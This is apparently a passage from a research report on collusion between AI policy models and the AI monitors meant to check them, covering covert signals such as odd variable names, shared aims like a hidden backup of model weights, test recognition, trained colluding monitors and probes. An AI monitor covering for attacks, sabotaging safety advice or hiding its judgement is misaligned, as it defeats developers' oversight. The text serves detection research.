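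Interpretability might distinguish collusion from a monitor being fooled by the signal, by showing whether the monitor still judged the attack to be harmful when it gave the low score. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, show that a model's internal judgement can differ from its stated verdict. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and then whether it was incorrect, and some models contradicted themselves. The researchers compared the activations for the same input under different instructions and removed the directions that changed with the instruction. The remaining activations predicted what the model said when asked whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.95, even on inputs where it had contradicted itself. These models were confused by the wording and were not concealing their judgement.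 If the method also worked on a monitor that was concealing its judgement, a high internal judgement of harm alongside a score of 0.20 would be strong evidence of collusion, and a low internal judgement would suggest that the signal had fooled the monitor.

A difference in score matters most when it changes the verdict, so the company should also count verdicts. Suppose it tests 200 attacks with and without the signal, and the monitor flags 190 without the signal but only 38 of those 190 with it. The monitor has then acted on the signal in 152 of 190 cases, or 80 per cent. The real catch rate also depends on how often the policy model would include the signal in real attacks, which this comparison can't measure.

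### How to build a fair pair

The two versions of an attack should differ only in the signal. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) state the general rule that a difference between two groups can be attributed to one variable only if the groups differ only in that variable and its effects. They apply this rule to collusion probes, which turned out to detect mostly whether an agent had been instructed to collude.

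Prompt-injection detectors can be unreliable when they are trained and tested without matched examples. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that message position and text length alone, without access to the model, were enough to pass the usual test with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes raised false alarms on 41 to 80 per cent of the same conversations with the injection removed. Adding such matched conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this to 4 to 27 per cent.

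A single substitution can change two things at once. In an experiment on how models explain their answers, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) switched which answer an expert in the prompt recommended. This also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the design could not separate the two effects. Similarly, replacing `item_count` with `heron_count` adds the signal but also makes the code look strange.

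The company can deal with this by testing a third name, `gull_count`, which is just as strange but has no agreed meaning. If both bird names raise the score by 0.07, the monitor is reacting to odd names in general. If the gull name leaves the score at 0.90 and the heron name lowers it to 0.20, oddness cannot be the reason. Testing a dozen neutral names would also show how much the score varies by chance. If they shift it by up to 0.03 in either direction, a difference of −0.02 is within chance variation.

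Other signals are harder to add without affecting how the code works. Reordering two functions can break a program, and a broken attack should get a lower score. So the company would have to run both versions and check that the fixed password still works in each.

### Conditions that have not arisen yet

A score difference of zero shows only how the monitor behaves under the test conditions. The monitor might act on `heron_count` only when the code change mentions customers who really exist, and the company's test accounts would never reveal this. Researchers have built models with such conditions, called "sleeper agents", which Mohsin and Rahman describe as models trained to switch to harmful behaviour on a trigger. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) also reports that a model's ordinary outputs can pass safety audits while its internal state differs from that of a safe model.

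Further training can also create the missing condition. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's training data. The model then gave better answers on newspaper and textbook passages but ranked chat messages the wrong way round. The information that probes could read about the texts hardly changed, so a fairly small amount of training had changed how the model used what it already encoded. A monitor that ignores `heron_count` today might therefore respond to it after an update, and the company would have to repeat the comparison.

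### What has to be excluded

The developer does not have to show that the monitor cannot recognise signals. It has to show that no signal the policy model could use makes the monitor approve noticeably more attacks, under any conditions in which the company will use it. For every such signal and condition, this means

P(approved | attack with signal) − P(approved | same attack without signal) ≤ *ε*,

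where *ε* (epsilon) is the largest increase in missed attacks that the developer will accept. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of attacks without a signal and the developer could live with 7 per cent, *ε* is 0.02.

This is enough when the company uses a fixed threshold and reviewers have time to read every flagged change. If reviewers read only the highest-scoring changes, or if the scores help train the policy model, the developer also has to limit the difference on harmless changes. It can't require this difference to be zero, because an honest and alert monitor will treat a covert mark as suspicious wherever it appears.

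To measure any of these differences, the company needs a candidate signal to add, just as it would to train a probe. A dictionary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word variable names, so testing them all on a single attack would take 2.5 billion runs of the monitor. Even that would miss signals that are not variable names.

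## Can a monitor collude when there is no signal?

A monitor can collude without a signal, at least when researchers train it to. Rivera and colleagues trained monitors that react to the misbehaviour itself. Each of their five habits applies only in certain cases, and the monitor should judge honestly in all others.

| Misbehaviour | The monitor learned to approve it | It learned to judge honestly | Trained monitors approved (Llama / Qwen) | Original models missed (Llama / Qwen) |
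|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a scoring rubric | if no human will read the review | if a human oversees the review | 95% / 95% | 1% / 16% |
| Wrong medical answers | if they come from itself or another AI | if they come from a human | 96% / 100% | 49% / 25% |
| Backdoors in code | in Python | in C++ or Java | 75% / 67% | 11% / 34% |
| Sabotaged research advice | in AI safety research | in other research | 94% / 100% | 14% / 12% |
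| Odd units of distance | furlongs | other unusual units | 100% / 100% | 0% / 27% |

The sabotage figures count only approvals in which the monitor's reasoning identified the sabotage.

The original models did badly in a few cells, mostly because of unfamiliar prompt formats, such as one that asks for the review as a haiku. On the formats that both original models handled well, they missed only 0 to 9 per cent, while the trained monitors still approved 97 to 100 per cent of the rubric gaming, wrong medical answers and furlongs, and 72 to 79 per cent of the backdoors. So the approvals come from the training, not the difficulty of the task. No format was easy enough to make this comparison for sabotage.

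Outside the five conditions, the trained monitors gave the right verdict 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 92 per cent for the original models. If a developer's test prompts all said that a human would read the review, the developer would probably never see the monitor cover for rubric gaming. The argument for examining monitors less closely is that collusion needs a cue to survive testing, and here the cue is part of the ordinary content of the case.

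### What the monitor writes down

In the sabotage transcript described earlier, an engineer asks how to oversee a large model that will write code and training material for its successor. The engineer explains that one bad file would spread and nobody could fully trace the damage, but the policy model recommends checking only a sample of the output. The advice contains no request for a cover-up, yet the trained monitor classifies the topic as safety research and then decides to cover for the sabotage. It plans to rely on the engineer's Monday deadline and avoid hedges "that would expose the cover". In its final assessment, it calls the advice defensible.

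In a second transcript, it is harder to tell from the monitor's writing whether it colluded. A program that solves a puzzle about potatoes contains a backdoor, a line that prints a wrong answer for one particular input. The original Llama model flags the line. The trained monitor writes that the program handles the edge cases properly and approves it without mentioning the line. It may have detected the backdoor and not reported it, or the training may have stopped it from checking for backdoors in Python at all.

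Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests. The models AISI had tested before solved problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that can do this much unwritten reasoning could recognise an attack without showing it in its reasoning text.

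### Correcting one habit and leaving others

A developer who catches a monitor colluding will probably retrain it. Rivera and colleagues tested how much this helps with the collusion that the developer has not caught. They assumed that the developer had found only the rubric gaming, wrote 300 honest reviews that flag it, and compared four ways of training on this material:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the monitor to reproduce the honest reviews.
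- Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer each honest review to a collusive review of the same work.
- Negative preference optimisation makes the collusive reviews less likely, while the monitor also practises on honest reviews of clean work.
- Contrastive weight steering trains one copy on honest reviews and another on collusive ones, and adds the difference between their weight changes to the monitor.

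Before the correction, the monitors approved about 91 per cent of the other four kinds of misbehaviour. Three of the methods reduced this rate to between 14 and 20 per cent. Direct preference optimisation reduced it less, to 27 per cent on Llama and 46 per cent on Qwen. After training on the same number of unrelated conversations, the approval rate was 56 per cent on Llama and 93 per cent on Qwen, so the content of the reviews mattered.

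The original models missed 18 to 25 per cent of the same items, so 14 to 20 per cent looks like a full recovery. But these figures are averages, and the individual results varied widely. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama monitors still approved about 50 per cent of the wrong medical answers, but the original Llama model missed 49 per cent, so honest mistakes could explain nearly all of that. The Qwen monitors still recognised and approved 42 per cent of the sabotage, compared with 12 per cent for the original Qwen model, so most of that looks like collusion that survived the fine-tuning.

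Testing only for the collusion it had caught would not show the developer how much other collusion remained. After supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or contrastive weight steering, the monitor approved only 1 to 2 per cent of the rubric gaming, but one of the three methods removed far less of the other collusion. A developer may not need to catch any collusion first, because training on 633 honest reviews of clean work removed 78 per cent of the uncaught collusion on average.

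These results show that collusion without a signal is possible in a model of this size, but not how often it would arise on its own. Rivera and colleagues say that the collusion they installed may be shallower than collusion that arose from ordinary training. They put all five habits into the same weights under one fictional identity, which may be why correcting one habit helped correct the others. They did not test whether the correction removed the collusion or only suppressed it.

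The method of counting sabotage also has a weakness. After negative preference optimisation, the Llama monitors approved 14 per cent of the sabotage, but only 1 per cent was counted as both recognised and approved. The monitors may have missed the other 13 per cent, or they may have seen it and stopped writing that they had.

### Approving an attack because it serves a shared aim

A monitor that shares an unintended aim with the policy model can work out which attacks to approve without a signal, from what each attack would achieve. Suppose the monitor and the policy model are copies of the same model, and training has left both with a preference for not being replaced. The company writes 200 test attacks that steal customer data, and the monitor flags 190 of them, because data theft does nothing for its aim. Then the policy model proposes a change that quietly keeps a backup of the model's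 weights on a spare server. The monitor recognizes that the backup serves its aim and gives the change a low suspicion score of 12.

Testing for a shared aim requires a different test from testing for a signal. The company could keep the attack the same and vary who gains from it. Rivera and colleagues ran this kind of test with wrong medical answers. They showed the monitor two versions of the same answer, the first attributed to itself or another AI and the second to somebody else. Before contrastive weight steering, the monitors often approved the first version and flagged the second. After steering, they flagged 89 per cent of the first versions on Llama and 72 per cent on Qwen, and still flagged 91 to 99 per cent of the second.

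Supervised fine-tuning also narrowed the gap on Llama, but partly because the monitor caught fewer of other people's errors, about 60 per cent, down from 96. A developer who checked only that the monitor treated both copies alike would have counted this as a success.

To run this kind of test, the company has to guess the model's aims. It can vary whether an attack helps the model survive or gain computing power, but it may not think of an aim it never intended and has never observed.

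### Knowing when it is a test

A monitor that can tell test attacks from real ones has another cue that the policy model doesn't have to supply.

Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with a task much like a monitor's. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, the result shows what they can recognise, not how often they would think about it while doing something else.

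A colluding monitor could do a lot of damage with this much accuracy. Suppose it approves every attack that it takes for real and treats the rest honestly, with a catch rate of 95 per cent. It takes 40 per cent of real attacks for real, but also 5 per cent of test attacks. The tests then show a catch rate of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, and the developer sees a fairly good monitor. The catch rate on real attacks is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57 per cent. If the monitor's impressions of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.84 is enough for this. (Real attacks may of course be harder to tell from test attacks than ordinary work is from an ordinary test.)

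Models sometimes act on the belief that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

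The effect can also go the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested whether six of its models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, but all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their performance seems to have depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, but when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. So even an honest monitor may score test attacks differently from real ones, and a gap between the two is not by itself evidence of collusion.

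Developers can make this cue weaker. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test setup whose transcripts none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real use. The choice of model to write the test attacks also matters. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, which model had written a real transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and all the judges found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. If the company used one model for the attacks and another for the real work, the monitor might be able to tell them apart by style.

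Interpretability can help here even if the monitor never mentions a test. In all six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the activations of some layers distinguish tests from real use. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing directions related to test awareness changed how safely the models behaved. The company could suppress such a direction in its monitor while the monitor reads the 200 test attacks. If the monitor then flags 120 instead of 190, and suppressing random directions has no such effect, it was probably stricter because it recognised the tests.

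### Recognising its own style

A monitor might also recognise the policy model's writing as its own and judge it leniently, since earlier evidence suggests that models favour their own text. A developer could weaken this cue by rewriting each action in neutral wording. However, when Li and colleagues had models rate real transcripts on a scale from real use to test, the models rated those from their own family almost the same as the others (0.498 against 0.521), so recognising a style need not lead to special treatment.

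### A wider condition than the absence of signals

The developer therefore cannot rule out collusion just by showing that a monitor does not recognise signals, or does not act on them. The monitor could still approve an attack because of what the attack achieves, where it takes place or who wrote it. The developer could try to rule out each of these reasons separately, but would have no way of knowing when the list was complete.

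What these cases have in common is that the monitor recognises the attack and reports a low score anyway. So the developer can instead require that the score match the monitor's own judgement. If *h* is the monitor's internal estimate that an action is harmful and *r* is the score it reports, both between 0 and 1, the condition is

*h* − *r* ≤ *δ*

for every action the company will send it, where *δ* (delta) is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. A monitor that internally puts the fixed-password change at 0.90 and reports 0.12 has a gap of 0.78, whatever made it do so. The condition only limits scores that are too low. A developer who also worries about false alarms would need a second limit in the other direction.

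Some dangerous monitors would still satisfy the condition. A cue might make a monitor read the code less carefully, so that it never notices the attack and *h* is low as well. The monitor that approved the potato program may have failed this way. Such a failure would not count as collusion on the usual definition, but the attack would still get through.

The word "harmful" causes a different problem, because a monitor that wants the model to survive might sincerely judge a secret backup of its weights to be harmless, or even good. Its low score would then match its judgement. So the researcher should look for a more specific judgement, such as whether the company would object to the change if it knew the change's purpose. A monitor can understand that the company would object without agreeing with the objection.

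### Reading the judgement from the activations

To measure *h*, a researcher would fit a probe on cases where the monitor has little reason to hide anything, such as crude attacks it flags and harmless changes it approves. They would then apply the probe to the company's real traffic and look for changes with a high probe reading but a low score from the monitor. This method requires no list of signals or aims, but the monitor must represent a harmful change the same way whether it reports the harm or covers for it.

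There is some support for this. The internal judgement that Jang and colleagues isolated stayed readable even when the models contradicted themselves, though those models were confused and not concealing anything. Taylor, lead author on AISI's monitorability work, writes as a personal view that white-box techniques (those that look inside the model) can usually find a hidden goal that someone has given a model and that the model knows about. Taylor adds that researchers may be working on an easy version of the problem today.

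Anthropic's audits already compare a model's internal states with its behaviour, but for test awareness rather than judgements of harm. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure from the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with its model Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reads each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readings connect a given state to the model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for test awareness, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The same procedure could look for a monitor that internally judges a change to be an attack and then approves it. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer would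 need that estimate for a monitor, because whether an attack gets through depends on how far the monitor's verdict departs from its internal judgement.

The timing of the probe probably matters too. In the sabotage transcript, the monitor recognises the sabotage, then spends several sentences planning how to present it as sensible. By the time it gives its verdict, its activations may mostly reflect that public justification. A probe applied while the monitor is reading the advice, or just after, has a better chance of detecting its original judgement.

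The larger difficulty is that honest models also show gaps. Laubrock's models encoded information about who had written a text but still gave wrong answers about its authorship, with no sign of an intention to deceive. Suppose an honest monitor shows a gap of more than 0.5 on 1 per cent of harmless changes, because the probe is noisy or the monitor fails to use what it has encoded. With 2,000 changes a day, that would produce 20 false alarms a day and take up all of the reviewers' time. The company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent to add only two checks a day. Even then, its reviewers would read about 730 harmless changes a year to find, at best, a few dozen attacks.

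If the probe were that good, the company could also use it to score changes directly, and flag any change that either the probe or the monitor scored highly. A deliberately false score from the monitor would then have little effect. But the company would depend on the probe instead, and would have to show that no attack could evade it.

Retraining the monitor is one way to check the probe. The original Llama model approved 79 per cent of the sabotage, mostly because it didn't notice it. The colluding version approved 94 per cent, but only 4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on honest reviews of rubric gaming. Those reviews contained no sabotage, so the colluding monitor could very likely already spot it. A developer could correct a copy of the monitor this way and run both on the same traffic. If the copy flags a change that the uncorrected monitor approved, and the probe also gives a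 high reading, the uncorrected monitor probably recognised the attack. If the copy flags the change but the probe reading isn't high, retraining may just have made the copy stricter. The method can also miss collusion, since the corrected Qwen monitors still approved 43 per cent of the sabotage.

### Where signals would matter most

Ruling out signals may still prevent most collusion if the monitor has no standing disposition to approve attacks. Such a monitor has no aim of its own to serve, so only something the policy model adds could lead it to approve an attack. Some evidence suggests that current models are close to having no such disposition. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four frontier models. In other AISI tests of whether models continue sabotage that has already begun, Mythos Preview did so in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent,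 Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

This reply assumes that the developer has already ruled out a standing disposition, which may be harder than ruling out signals. AISI urges caution about its own figures because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. A model that behaves well as an agent may also still be dishonest as a monitor. After training by Rivera and colleagues, Llama wrote Python backdoors in only 9 per cent of the cases meant to trigger them but approved 75 per cent of the backdoors it reviewed. The figures for Qwen were 3 and 67 per cent.

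It is also unclear why a monitor with no disposition to collude would respond to a signal. An agreed signal is useful mainly to partners who already want to cooperate. An honest monitor would respond only if training had linked the signal to approval, by accident or through tampering, or if the text fooled the monitor, as a prompt injection does.

A signal is more useful to a monitor that is willing to approve attacks but can't tell which ones are real. If the company's tests look like ordinary work and include attacks that would serve the model's aims, the monitor has little else to help it distinguish tests from real attacks, and approving a test attack could expose it. A mark that appears only in the policy model's real attacks would identify them. Better tests therefore make a search for signals more informative, because they leave a colluding monitor with fewer other cues.

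## Can probes trained on known collusion find it in a monitor?

A researcher with examples of collusion can train a probe on them and run it on a monitor's activations. Researchers have tried this on groups of AI agents that discuss a question and vote, and the first results were almost perfect. Later tests showed that the probes had mostly learned to detect an instruction to collude, which a real monitor's prompt would not contain.

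### From example runs to an alarm

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called NARCBench. Its core is 50 committee scenarios in 17 domains, such as hiring, insurance and medical ethics. In one, four AI agents on a hospital committee decide which of two patients should get a liver. The medical evidence slightly favours a 45-year-old teacher, but two agents have secret instructions to argue for a retired executive because a big donor wants this. These two agree on tactics in a private channel. All four then discuss the case publicly for three rounds and vote. A second run of the same scenario has four honest agents and no private channel.

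The researchers turned these runs into a detector in five steps:

1. They checked which agents had really colluded. Some ignored the instruction, so the researchers kept only runs in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination. This left 36 of the 50 collusive runs.
2. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the network.
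3. They put the activations on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict whether an agent is a colluder. The honest examples came from the same runs, so both groups had read the same public discussion. The weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along it.
4. They combined the four agents' scores into one number for the group.
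5. They tested the probe on other kinds of task without retraining it.

To use the result as an alarm, a developer also has to set a threshold, usually from the scores of honest groups.

Suppose a network has two activations and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). An agent with scaled activations of 2 and 1 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the other three agents score 1.5, 0.1 and −0.2. Peak Suspicion, the simplest way to combine the scores, takes the highest, 2.0. Deception Split assumes exactly two colluders and subtracts the average of the lower two scores from the average of the higher two, which gives 1.75 − (−0.05) = 1.8.

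Deception Split (*S*) has a statistical justification if honest scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* and colluding raises an agent's score by some unknown amount. The scores then fit "the top two agents collude" better than "nobody colludes" by a factor of exp(*S*²/2*σ*²), which is about 5 when *S* = 1.8 and *σ* = 1. This factor somewhat overstates the evidence for collusion, because the method picks the most suspicious pair after seeing the scores. The formula also assumes that the four scores are independent, which is doubtful when the agents read each other's messages.

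Of the other three methods, one trains a second classifier on summary figures such as the range of the scores, and another trains one on the joined activations of all four agents. The third, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe. Rose and colleagues argue that probably no method is best everywhere, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in each.

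### Results on new tasks

NARCBench has six more types of scenario for testing: code review, stock recommendations, a software release, a shared knowledge base, a research report and a news story. It also includes the blackjack game from Molinari and Bettineschi's card-counting example. Two agents invent a new code for their table talk before each of 20 games. In one game, a question meant the deck was unfavourable, a brief factual statement meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant it was favourable. In another, a complaint about the weather meant the deck was unfavourable.

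On each of four open models, the best of the five methods separated collusive from honest card games with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. On the other six scenario types, the best method averaged between 0.72 and 0.93. But the best method differed from model to model, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. On the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 on the card game, so a developer could easily have chosen one that was no better than guessing.

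Collusion in the card game is hard to detect for a model that reads only the conversation. Given examples from the committee scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive games and raised no false alarms. Given examples of card counting, it caught all 20, so the text contained enough evidence to detect the collusion when the model had relevant examples.

Detection worked best overall on Llama-3.1-70B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method on this model caught every collusive card game but only 38% of the collusion in the other scenarios. The card-game result is less impressive than it sounds because there were only 20 honest games, so a 1% false-alarm rate means no false alarms at all. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest games would still flag none of the 20 about 12% of the time.

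### Collusion that nobody asked for

The probes did much worse when agents colluded without instructions. Rose and colleagues had two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A limit on message length kept the agents from sending enough of their work for a proper check, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. The best method, trained on the committee scenarios, reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five methods were no better than chance.

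Claude Sonnet 5 judged from the agents' written justifications and reflections that they stated the coordination explicitly in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. A monitor that reads only text would have had very little evidence of collusion. The lack of explicit statements also makes the labels uncertain. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may have colluded on purpose or may just have shown poor judgement. If many of them were just careless, a probe for collusion should not flag them, and a developer can learn little about the probe's quality from the 0.73 figure.

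Mohsin and Rahman ran their own probe on episodes released by this setting's creators. The probe got an AUROC of 0.50, while a classifier that only counts words got 0.89. The agents in those episodes talked openly about the collusion. So the same setting can produce both silent and open collusion, and the probes did poorly on both.

A second test imitated the unsanctioned message board of the July incident. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use, and the methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. These figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work, because there were only four positive cases and the probe was trained on a different model from the one it was tested on.

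### Instruction, goal and decision

In the committee scenarios, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent had one. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving all four agents the same final question, but the instruction was still in each colluder's system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first), so it still affected the activations at the last token. The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it found no difference. This shows that the method doesn't produce differences where none exist, but not whether the original probe detected collusion or only the instruction to collude.

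Mohsin and Rahman separate three variables that the original test had lumped together:

- *I* is 1 if the agent's context contains an instruction to collude.
- *G* is 1 if the agent holds a collusive goal, whether it comes from an instruction or from training.
- *D* is 1 if the agent decides to act on the goal.

All three variables are 1 for colluders and 0 for ordinary honest agents, so comparing the two groups can't show which variable a probe detects. The researchers therefore added refusers, which receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along. For a refuser, *I* is 1 and *D* is 0. The equivalent in a monitor would be an honest model that recognises the signal and flags the attack anyway.

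The study ran 2,500 committee episodes with groups of three to eight agents, all played by the open model Qwen3-14B. The published NARCBench probe could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). Training the same kind of probe on the new data didn't help, because its honest examples still came only from agents that had not been told to collude.

AcMAS, a detector that works quite differently, has the same weakness. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed it to flag any agent whose activations differ too much from those of normal agents. It averages the activations of normal agents, each scaled to length 1, and computes

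*δ* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*),

where *h* is the agent's final-layer activations at its last token and *μ* is the average. The cosine measures how closely the two directions agree, so *δ* is 0 for the same direction and 1 for directions at right angles. The average needs no examples of attacks, although the threshold does. Xu and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.94 when agents work in rounds and 0.93 when they work independently. Detectors based on who talks to whom got 0.72 and 0.38.

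The attackers in those tests used harmful prompts or messages to take over agents, so the affected agents had again read something that normal agents had not. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector because its code is not public. Their version flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. It also flagged 76 per cent of agents with an honest instruction to work together, and 19 per cent of agents with no extra instruction. It seems to detect that an agent has read something unusual. At a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent, the imaginary company would get 380 false alarms a day from its 2,000 daily code changes.

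### Training with refusers

The obvious remedy is to include refusers among the honest examples, which seems to work at first. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to distinguish colluders from refusers, honest coordinators and several other kinds of innocent agent. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of collusion attempts before any vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

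But the refusers' prompts contain an extra sentence, so the probe could succeed by detecting an instruction that lacks it. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In the same test, it fell to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 on two larger models. The test is somewhat unfair to the probe, which was never trained on inputs with the instruction and private messages removed.

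A test that didn't change the prompt supports the same conclusion. In some runs, agents were told to collude but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59 per cent of these runs, compared with 90 per cent of runs in which agents colluded and 5 per cent of those in which they openly refused.

### Agents that choose for themselves

To see whether the activations also contain the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that let each decide whether to join the collusion. By a loose standard, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. The number who joined fell to 674 under a strict standard, which required both a private agreement and a vote for the target. A probe trained to separate joiners from refusers can't rely on the instruction, because both groups received it.

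The table compares this probe with the one trained on refusers. The last row concerns agents whose goal came from training.

| Groups compared | What differs besides what they write | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | refusal sentence, goal, decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | nothing | 0.61 | 0.73 |
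| Joiners and refusers with the same prompt | decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a trained-in goal and agents with honest training | weights, goal, decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The free-choice probe picks up some information about the decision, since it still reaches 0.73 without the instruction. But it works poorly as an alarm. With the instruction restored and several kinds of innocent agent added to its training data, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Training it on more joiners didn't help.

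The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, so it partly detects agreement between agents rather than a plan to deceive. The colluding monitor in the earlier example approves about 45 attacks a year. If the probe caught 45 per cent of these too, the company would find about 20 a year and would have to check about 7,300 false alarms.

### A goal in the weights

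Real collusion in a monitor would probably come from its weights, because the developer writes the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by training one set of additional weights on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed from the context, and another set on honest coordinators' replies. They then gave every agent the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents with the collusive weights voted for the target in 96 per cent of cases, and agents with the honest weights never did.

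The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from those with honest training at an AUROC of 0.995. It reached 0.991 on messages written before any of them had argued for the target in public. So the probe responds to more than the text of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it mostly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, regardless of how the agent came to have it.

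The threshold was less reliable. When set to give 1 per cent false alarms on ordinary committees, it flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21 per cent of runs with honest training and 28 per cent of runs with the original weights. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14 per cent of the runs with the goal. A company with one suspect monitor would find detection even harder, because it would have no honest copy for comparison.

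The probe may be detecting some other trace that the colluders' replies left in the weights, such as a particular tone, instead of the goal. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the researchers trained each set of weights only once. Other researchers have tested probes on goals trained into single models.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the probe's direction affects what the agents do. When they erased it from the colluders' activations during writing, the success rate of collusion fell from 41 to 26 per cent. When they erased a random direction instead, the rate was 43 per cent. Adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. The direction therefore contributes to successful collusion but isn't enough to cause it.

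A researcher could do the same with a monitor by erasing the direction while the monitor reads attacks that carry a signal. Suppose the monitor gives the fixed-password change with `heron_count` a suspicion score of 0.20 normally, 0.85 with the direction erased, and 0.21 with a random direction erased. The direction is then probably part of the mechanism that lowers the score, and this result would be much stronger evidence of that than a high AUROC.

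Mohsin and Rahman report that when Das and colleagues (2026) told colluders that a probe was monitoring them, the probe caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC barely changed. In Mohsin and Rahman's own version of the experiment, recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent after a warning, and to 55 per cent when the colluders were also instructed to evade the probe. Scores fell for honest agents too, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. None of these agents had been trained to evade the probe, and such training could make colluders much harder to detect.

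### Other shortcuts

A detector can also score well because it has seen the outcome. A collusion attempt counts as successful if the colluders vote for the target, so a rule that flags any group with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but catches nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman point out that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. When they moved the test to before the vote, the scores of two language models that read the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

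A classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54 for colluders versus refusers, which is one more reason to include refusers in the test.

Comparisons between probes and text monitors can also mislead. In 57 per cent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best reader of public positions they could, and it caught only 5 per cent of all attempts. The probe's large lead over text monitors therefore comes mainly from its access to the secret instruction. A score-only monitor, by contrast, receives only a code change, which a second monitor can also read. There is little reason to use a probe there unless it finds something the second monitor would miss.

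### How close these cases come to a monitor

The player who receives the signals in the card game, called the Big Player, acts much like a colluding monitor. It reads a harmless-looking remark, works out what its partner means and responds with a number, its bet. In one game it bet nothing on an unfavourable deck, 50 dollars on a neutral one and 250 on a favourable one. A colluding monitor would read `heron_count`, work out what it means and respond with a suspicion score.

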